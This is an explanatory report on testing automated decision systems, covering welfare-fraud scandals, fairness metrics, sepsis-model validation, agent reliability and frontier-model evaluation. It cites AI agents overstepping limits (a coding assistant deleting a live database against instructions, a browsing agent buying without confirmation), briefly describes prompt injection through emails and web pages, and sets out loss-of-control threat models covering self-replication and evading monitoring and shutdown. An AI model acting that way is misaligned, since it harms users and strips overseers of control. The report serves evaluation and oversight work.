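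The model selected whom to check, but officials decided what counted as fraud and how to punish it. If the model had been even-handed, the same process would still have produced false accusations, though they would have been spread more fairly. The official report on the scandal warned that it could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

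### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model it developed from 2021 to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city reported in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model used 15 data points, that the city had trained it on historical data and analysed its bias before the pilot, and that an employee would check each application it flagged.

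The first version gave biased results in testing, so the city revised it. When the revised model processed real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city then scrapped the model. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of it, along with data on real applicants. They reported, in an account published by the Pulitzer Center, that the city had followed emerging best practice at great expense and still found its system neither fair nor effective.

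The direction of the bias may also have changed. In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the technology speaker Mark writes that the early model wrongly targeted migrants and men, and that after the city reweighted the training data, the later model targeted Dutch nationals and women. This is a secondhand account, but the pattern is plausible. Reweighting adjusts how much each past case influences the model until its errors on those cases balance across groups. New applicants may differ from past ones, and correcting for nationality can disturb the balance between men and women. Some of the change could also be chance, given the small number of applicants in a pilot.

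Amsterdam's live pilot caught the fault, and the city acted on the result. Australia also ran a pilot, but went ahead without evaluating it properly. Amsterdam was left with a question of policy, rather than law or software, about whether a city should rank applicants by suspicion at all when careful work does not make the ranking fair. A Dutch commission went further in May 2026 and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

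### Why most flagged people may be innocent

Even if fraud detection software had no bias and the law were clear, most of the claims it flags could be honest, because fraud is rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The tool would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones.

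| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged claims, about 15%, are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to one, so even a 5% error rate results in more than five honest claims flagged for every fraudulent one caught.

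Several measures describe this table, and they are easy to confuse:

- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the tool flags, here 5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, here 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, here 15%.
- Calibration applies to tools that give each claim a probability. A tool is calibrated if, among all the claims it scores at 20%, about 20% turn out to be fraudulent.

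Overall accuracy, the figure a vendor is most likely to advertise, is nearly useless here because a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. This tool classifies 949,500 claims correctly, so it is 95% accurate.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would flag 90,000 fraudulent claims and 45,000 legitimate ones, and its precision would rise to 67%. A pilot on suspicious cases therefore can't show how precise the tool would be across the whole population. To reach a precision of even 50% at the original base rate, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% while still catching as much fraud.

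### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

A standard that requires error rates by group must also specify which rates should be equal. Precision and error rates both seem like reasonable choices, but a tool generally cannot equalise both across groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true, because the measures are tied together:

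FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, PPV the positive predictive value (precision) and p the base rate. The identity follows from counting the people flagged in a group of N. The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) guilty people and, for each of them, wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV innocent people. Dividing the total number of innocent people flagged by the number of innocent people in the group, N × (1 − p), gives the FPR.

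Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 claimants, and 2% of claims are fraudulent in group A and 4% in group B. The table shows what happens if the agency holds precision equal across the groups, and what happens if it holds the false positive rate equal instead. In both cases the tool catches 90% of fraud in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 4,000 |
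| Fraudulent claims caught | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| With precision fixed at 50%: honest people flagged | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| False positive rate that results | 1.8% | 3.75% |
| With the false positive rate fixed at 2%: honest people flagged | 1,960 | 1,920 |
| Precision that results | 48% | 65% |

If the tool is equally precise for both groups, an honest person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A. If the false positive rates are equal instead, a flag is much stronger evidence of fraud in group B than in group A. The agency could equalise both measures only by catching about 44% of the fraud in group B instead of 90%. The conflict disappears if both groups have the same rate of fraud or if the tool never flags an honest person, but neither is likely in practice.

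Agencies can't choose between these measures on mathematical grounds alone. For welfare systems, there is a good case for starting with the false positive rate, because honest claimants bear the harm of false flags and this rate measures their chance of being flagged. The case is strongest where a flag suspends someone's payments. Where a flag leads only to a quick look at documents the agency already holds, precision may matter more, because it determines how much staff time is wasted. A standard should require agencies to report all of these rates and to state before launch which one they will hold equal and why.

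The base rates themselves may be wrong. Suppose that 2% of claims in both groups are fraudulent, but investigators examine 5% of claims in group A and 10% in group B. For every 100,000 claims in each group, they will find about 100 cases in A and 200 in B. A model trained on those records would rate group B as twice as risky only because investigators examined twice as many of its claims. Calibration checks on the same records would not reveal the problem. Any model whose training data record whom officials investigated is exposed to this error, including one trained on records like those of the Dutch authority. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claims, flagged or not, and use the results to estimate the true rates.

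### What a standard should require

Before any work on accuracy, the agency should identify the legal power for each step, including the power to demand information and the power to charge a penalty, and a lawyer outside the project should confirm that the software's calculation is the one the statute prescribes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation to be lawful and include any legal advice on this. It also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, which Australia is still working on. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has given the job to the Attorney-General. Kate Chaney MP, who complained that the framework "still doesn't exist", introduced a rival version in September, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill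 2026* (2026).

Testers should check that each data field measures what the program uses it to measure. Robodebt used the tax office's income figures, which were accurate as annual totals, as misleading estimates of fortnightly income. Testers should also trace a sample of records back to their source, look for duplicates (Robodebt sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name was recorded in two different ways) and identify inputs that could be proxies for ethnicity or another protected characteristic. To calculate error rates by group, they need data on those characteristics, which privacy law can make hard to use. The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act extends the legal basis for some such processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

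Agencies often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. Testers can check this safeguard by measuring how people and software perform together. They would give caseworkers files with known answers, attach wrong flags to some of them, and compare the decisions with those of caseworkers who see no flags. In the example of the million claims, if reviewers clear 80% of the wrong flags, 9,900 honest people still face an accusation. If reviewers tend to trust the software and clear only 20%, the number rises to 39,600. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

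The test should use the instructions and time limits that reviewers have at work. According to a whistleblower's account in the extracts from Self Employed Australia, Robodebt staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided. Even a skilled reviewer adds little protection under that restriction.

An agency should separately test whether people receive, understand and can respond to its notices. It can send draft letters to a small group and measure how many do. Robodebt's first letters left out the responsible team's phone number because officials wanted to push people online, and many letters went to old addresses. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. If only 40% of people respond to a notice, the agency should treat the notice as a failure and not take the other 60%'s silence as an admission that they owe money.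 The Robodebt inquiry also recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how their automated decisions work, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

Appeals protect individuals and also give evaluators test results with almost no extra work. Members of an Australian tribunal repeatedly set aside Robodebts because averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. A standard should require the agency to publish how many appeals succeed and on what grounds. After a ruling against the method itself, rather than its use in one case, the agency should have to suspend the system until an independent reviewer has examined it.

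The agency cannot rely on appeals alone to monitor the system, because the people worst affected may be the least able to appeal. After launch, it should keep auditing random decisions, recalculate error rates by group and collect warnings from front-line staff. It should also avoid measures of success that errors can improve. Robodebt's managers tracked completed reviews and money saved, and both figures looked better the more false debts the system raised. The inquiry recommended giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and usability. That body might be an institute or a regulator.

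### Canada's four levels and the EU's high-risk duties

Canada already requires some of this of its federal departments. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase, repeat it before the system goes into use and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The final percentage determines the level:

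| Level | Impact | Score | Outside peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | Not required |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Required, with at least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | Required, with at least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Required |

Higher levels also require more human involvement in decisions. Every level requires legal consultation, testing and monitoring of outcomes, and a way to challenge decisions.

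One weakness of the scoring is that a single point on a self-completed form can change which safeguards apply. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. If it has 62 mitigation points, it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 45% and moves it to Level II. With 61, it stays in Level III. Another weakness is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it lets a department lower its score by not finding out the answers to risk questions.

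The assessment sorts systems by potential harm and does not measure how well they work. It would probably still have helped with Robodebt, because officials must state whether the project needs new legal authority, and a published answer would have been harder to conceal than an internal memo. But it could not have stopped officials who were willing to give a false answer.

The EU's AI Act sets out a list of high-risk uses, which includes helping to decide who gets essential public benefits, along with uses in areas such as employment, education and migration. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Public bodies that use the systems also have duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental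 rights. These obligations cover the technology in more depth than Canada's questionnaire does, and they also apply to private companies.

But the Act covers only AI, which it defines by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that just executes rules written by people. Smart Check would count as AI because it learned from past cases, but Robodebt's averaging rule probably would not. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Canadian directive applies to a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, so it covers both learned rules and rules written by people. A national standard should do the same.

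The EU duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those for essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefits system can affect many people in a sixteen-month delay. Robodebt's online version raised its first 99,404 averaged debts less than five months after its full launch. European data protection and equality law still applies in the meantime, but it does not specify which error rates an agency should measure or how it should test its reviewers.

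## How should technical failures in deployed AI systems be tested?

A system has a technical failure when it falls short of its purpose, which may itself be sound. Robodebt was different because its software followed a faulty specification. To find technical failures, testers need to examine the whole system in the conditions where people will use it.

### How systems fail

Documented failures come about in at least five ways, and each needs a different kind of test:

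- Plain error and fabrication: a language model produces plausible text, which may be false. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Testers can ask questions with known answers, along with questions outside the system's subject that it ought to decline.
- Changed conditions: a system may lose accuracy when the people, equipment or record-keeping differ from those its developer used, as happened with a widely used model for predicting sepsis. The remedy is to test on local data and repeat the test after any change.
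- Inconsistency: the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often could not do so every time.
- Insecure handling of outside content: an assistant that reads emails or web pages may treat text inside them as instructions, so a stranger who wrote that text can influence what it does. Agents can also mishandle private data with no attacker involved, as the Singaporean and South Korean institutes found when they tested routine office tasks. Deliberate misuse by the system's own user is a separate problem.
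- Interaction: parts that work separately may fail together. In one hospital group's data, a rule for muting repeated alerts removed almost all the value of the model behind them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

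Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of them and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, about 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

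The problem was in how Epic defined sepsis, not in its arithmetic. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already noticed. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

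Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing mattered. They scored the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways:

| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
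| Scores from before staff ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks excellent because the model could use information that came from clinicians already suspecting sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a problem called label leakage. The last row is closest to what a doctor needs, which is a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, and there the model did no better than chance. Scores calculated earlier also use less information about the patient, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

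Results elsewhere were no better. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of the cases that arose within six hours, and its median warning time was zero minutes. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals that most need a warning system.

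Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare them fairly, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
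|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four sites, and Epic's estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was reasonable this time. But no single alert threshold would suit every site. If a national rule set the threshold at a score of 30, Michigan would miss more than 40% of cases, while Emory would flag more patients than it needed to catch 60% of its cases.

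The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model flagged about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). A standard should require testers to report such exclusions next to the main result.

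Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's peak score, they measured an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, which is closer to how a nurse encounters the alerts. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

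Hospitals often mute alerts to avoid overloading staff. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful ones. This result comes from one hospital group, and Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they evaluated individual scores from locally adjusted versions. Still, the muting rule was not part of the model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed its effect.

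In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported a bad result, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version.

### Testing the whole system

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, sets out a procedure for systems built on language models. Suppose an airline connects a language model to its refund policy, its booking database and a tool that pays customers. Testers could apply the procedure like this:

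1. Identify the risks. They list what the assistant can do and what would happen if each safeguard failed. A model alone might invent a historical fact, but this assistant could invent a refund policy, pay the wrong amount or tell a customer that it had paid when it had not.
2. Build a realistic environment. They reach the assistant as customers do, with the same memory, filters and tools, but connect it to a copy of the database so that no real money moves.
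3. Assemble representative data. They map the kinds of request before sampling from each, including vague questions, rare fares and hostile messages.
4. Choose measures of outcome and process. The outcome is whether the right customer received the right amount. The process includes whether the assistant checked the customer's identity and described its own actions truthfully.
5. Combine graders. A fixed rule can check the amount, a second language model can judge whether the explanation was clear, and people can review a sample of both.

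In the fourth step, testers should check the exact order of actions when the airline requires one, such as checking identity before opening a booking. If the assistant may solve a problem in several ways, they should check milestones and the final state of the database instead, because checking the order would penalize good solutions that they did not expect.

The fifth step needs several kinds of grader because each has a weakness. Fixed rules cannot interpret unusual answers, human experts are slow and costly, and a language model used as a grader may contradict itself or share the biases of the system it is grading. Testers should therefore compare the language model's grades with those of experts before relying on it.

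Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. Singapore AISI reported that agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled sensitive data along the way. A test that scored only the finished work would have missed these failures.

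Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark where no accepted one exists. Testers can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs on average, and require the developer to fix and retest any that appear. For everything else, they can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. The comparison with people is often the most useful to a public body, because it shows what citizens would gain or lose from the change. But it can also make a poor system look acceptable if the existing service is bad.

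### Singapore's Starter Kit

Singapore has also published more detailed guidance for companies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital sector. It is voluntary and covers applications that use large language models (LLMs) to produce text. Testers begin with the output of the whole application, then examine its components to find the cause of a failure:

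| Risk | Test of the output | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions inside and outside the application's subject | The step that retrieves documents for the model |
| Bias in decisions | Compare results across groups, and change one personal attribute at a time | The model, its standing instructions and the input filters |
| Undesirable content | Record what kinds appear, how often and how easily | Filters and standing instructions |
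| Data leakage | Record which sensitive data appear, how often and how easily | Filters and standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Measure resistance to hostile instructions, both from users and inside outside content | Filters and standing instructions |

When testing for undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check whether the application has become too cautious to be helpful. Otherwise, an application that refused every request would get a perfect score.

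The guidance is partly based on a pilot in which AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, and IMDA matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some common contexts but none for bias or data leakage, because the right test depends on what the application is used to decide and which records it can access.

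IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark and lets each organisation set its own, since a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. That is reasonable for voluntary guidance, but a firm could pass by choosing a low mark after seeing its results. A binding standard would need to make firms record the mark and their reasons before testing. The kit's first version leaves AI agents largely to later editions.

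### Why agents fail on long tasks

When an agent carries out a task in many steps, a small error rate at each step compounds. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, and about a 37% chance of completing 100. To complete 50 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 5,000 steps.

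Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, and if it corrected half of them, its success rate over 50 steps would rise to about 78%. Errors may also cluster, so that one misunderstanding spoils a few tasks and leaves the rest untouched. But later steps can be harder than early ones because the agent has more to keep track of. Testers therefore can't calculate reliability on long tasks from a test of short ones, and have to run the long tasks.

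A single wrong step can have serious consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

An average success rate doesn't show how predictably an agent fails, which users need to know. For example, two agents might each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its owner can give those two to a person. The second solves every task four times out of five, so its owner can't predict which attempts will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results across tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

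The choice of summary also matters. If the second agent's runs are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of solving it all five times. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness to changes in wording, tools and data formats; predictability, meaning whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong; and safety, which here means how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. The researchers measured 12 quantities across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

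Accuracy rose over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well when the researchers deliberately caused tool failures, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Newer models estimated their average chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. In the airline tasks, recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was still an incorrect charge or refund.

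The exact scores should be read with caution because the researchers used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged the rule-breaking. They also dropped 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because those tasks contained errors. Companies have since released stronger models. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so the gap should eventually close if accuracy keeps rising. Until then, a standard should require testers to repeat runs and reword requests. It should also require them to report severe failures separately, because an average can hide rare ones.

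How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews each change, but not an acceptable replacement for that programmer. Singapore's governance framework for agents, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, makes people ultimately accountable for what agents do. Testers can plant mistakes in an agent's work to measure how well those people catch them.

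### When agents work in teams

Organisations increasingly divide a job among several agents, and good results from one agent do not guarantee good results from a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

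The instructions required the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them septic, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

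Programs from teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs from a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the gap was about 59 percentage points. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An evaluator who saw only one of the two tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

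The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to fix the fault when they noticed them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because another language model labelled the behaviour and the link was weaker in the news task.

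Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a safety specification at the start. Together, these measures brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of that level in the news task.

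All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible, so the results don't predict how often ordinary teams of agents fail. The comparison also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the permitted cost. Even so, a developer can't use results from one agent to show that a team of agents is safe, and a standard should require a new test whenever an organisation changes the number of agents or how they share the work.

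### What to fix for every sector

A national standard can specify how testers work and what they report, while sector regulators decide which errors matter most and how many are tolerable:

| Subject | Rule for every sector | Left to sector rules |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Test the complete system, and record the version of every component | Which uses need an independent tester |
| Correct answer | Define it before testing, and explain how it matches the decision a user faces | The definition itself, such as the clinical criteria for sepsis |
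| Data | Use cases from the place of use, and report every exclusion | Which groups and rare cases to include |
| Repetition | Repeat runs, reword requests and simulate tool failures | How many repetitions, with more for agents that act without approval |
| Pass mark | Set it before testing, and report severe failures separately | The mark, and the failures that always mean rejection |
| Retesting | Test again after a change to the model, tools, data or users | How often to test when nothing has changed |

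The second row would have exposed the weakness in Epic's first model, because Epic would have had to explain why the moment a doctor ordered antibiotics was a suitable starting point for a tool meant to warn doctors.

Results are harder to compare when each sector sets its own pass marks, a problem Singapore AISI lists as unsolved. The four-hospital sepsis study offers a partial solution. Wong and colleagues fixed the share of cases caught, let the score that triggers an alert vary by site, and compared the number of false alarms. A health regulator could require the same calculation from every hospital without imposing a single threshold.

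Local testing takes skills that a small hospital may not have. In the same study, each site analysed its own records and shared only the results, so no patient data left the hospital. An institute could write and check the analysis program once, then give it to every hospital to run.

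## How should frontier models be evaluated for severe harm?

Testers can't stage a terrorist attack to see how much a frontier model would help, whereas a hospital can compare a sepsis alert with what later happened to the patient. Testers have to measure a skill that an attacker would need but that is safer to test, and then argue from the results to the risk of an attack. That argument can go wrong at several points, so a standard should require testers to write it out in full.

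### From a feared outcome to a test

Much of the method comes from AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024. The steps below use the example of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon:

1. Describe the threat. Testers state who would act, with what skills and money, and list the stages that person would have to complete. AISI calls this risk modelling. It often needs secret information about real groups, which is one reason for a government to do it.
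2. Find the step that now stops people. Many people can look up a fact about a virus, but far fewer can plan an experiment that works or tell why one has failed. AI adds most to the danger where it removes an obstacle of that kind.
3. Design a safe stand-in. Testers choose a task that needs the same skill but can't itself cause harm, and ask specialists whether success at it would carry over to the real thing.
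4. Elicit the model's full ability. Testers improve the prompts, supply tools, train the model further and get around its refusals, as a determined attacker would. They keep the tasks they use for this separate from the tasks they score, or the result will be too high.
5. Compare. A score means little until testers know what people achieve without the model. They can compare it with experts, or run a human uplift study in which the novices without the model may use the internet.
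6. Test the safeguards. With refusals and filters switched back on, skilled attackers try to get past them, and testers record how long it takes.
7. State what follows. The report names the stage that has become easier, for whom and by how much, and lists the stages that nobody tested.

The same steps lead to quite different tests for other threats:

| Step | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber offence | Loss of human control |
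|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice tries to make a dangerous substance | Criminals break into a company's network | An AI agent acts against its operators' wishes, and they can't stop it |
| Present obstacle | Practical laboratory knowledge | Skilled labour to link many small steps into an attack | The limits of the model's abilities, and the people and software watching it |
| Stand-in task | Planning and correcting laboratory procedures under controlled conditions | Attacking a simulated network | Simplified self-copying tasks, and simulations with a chance to break the rules |
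| Comparison | Scientists with PhDs, and novices with the internet alone | The time a human expert would need | Earlier models |
| Safeguards to test | Refusals and filters | Refusals and filters | Monitoring software and the means of shutting the agent down |

Doing all of this for every model would take too long, so AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another one or two weeks of manual work, and a very worrying result leads to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps an uplift study. The weakness of this approach is that a dangerous model could look harmless in the first tier and never reach the better tests. A standard could reduce this risk by randomly selecting some apparently harmless models for the deeper tiers.

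Testers also need to cover every part of a threat. AISI found that a model's performance could differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence of poor performance in the others.

### The baseline of December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Unless it noted otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times per model. These are some of the main results:

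| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions, on which PhD-level experts scored 38% | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above the experts |
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% completed (early 2024) | 50% completed |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
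| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% completed (2023) | 60% completed |

The differences from expert scores are relative, so a model that scores 60% above the experts' 38% gets about 61%, well short of full marks. The experts' low score also shows how hard the questions were.

### Biological and chemical misuse

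Answering questions about biology is only an early stage of the threat. AISI therefore asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and had grading models score them out of ten. A score below five meant something essential was missing. AISI then had selected protocols carried out in a laboratory to check whether the scores were accurate. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024. Some also gave advice on failed experiments that was up to 90% better than that of experts.

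An uplift study came closest to testing whether frontier models could help non-experts cause severe harm. Non-experts wrote a protocol for a virology task, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds of one to nine, the result would imply that about 34% succeeded with AI, with a confidence interval of 24% to 47%. If only 1% had succeeded without AI, the same ratio would imply about 4.5% with it. A standard should require testers to publish both groups' success rates, since a reader can't judge the danger from the ratio alone.

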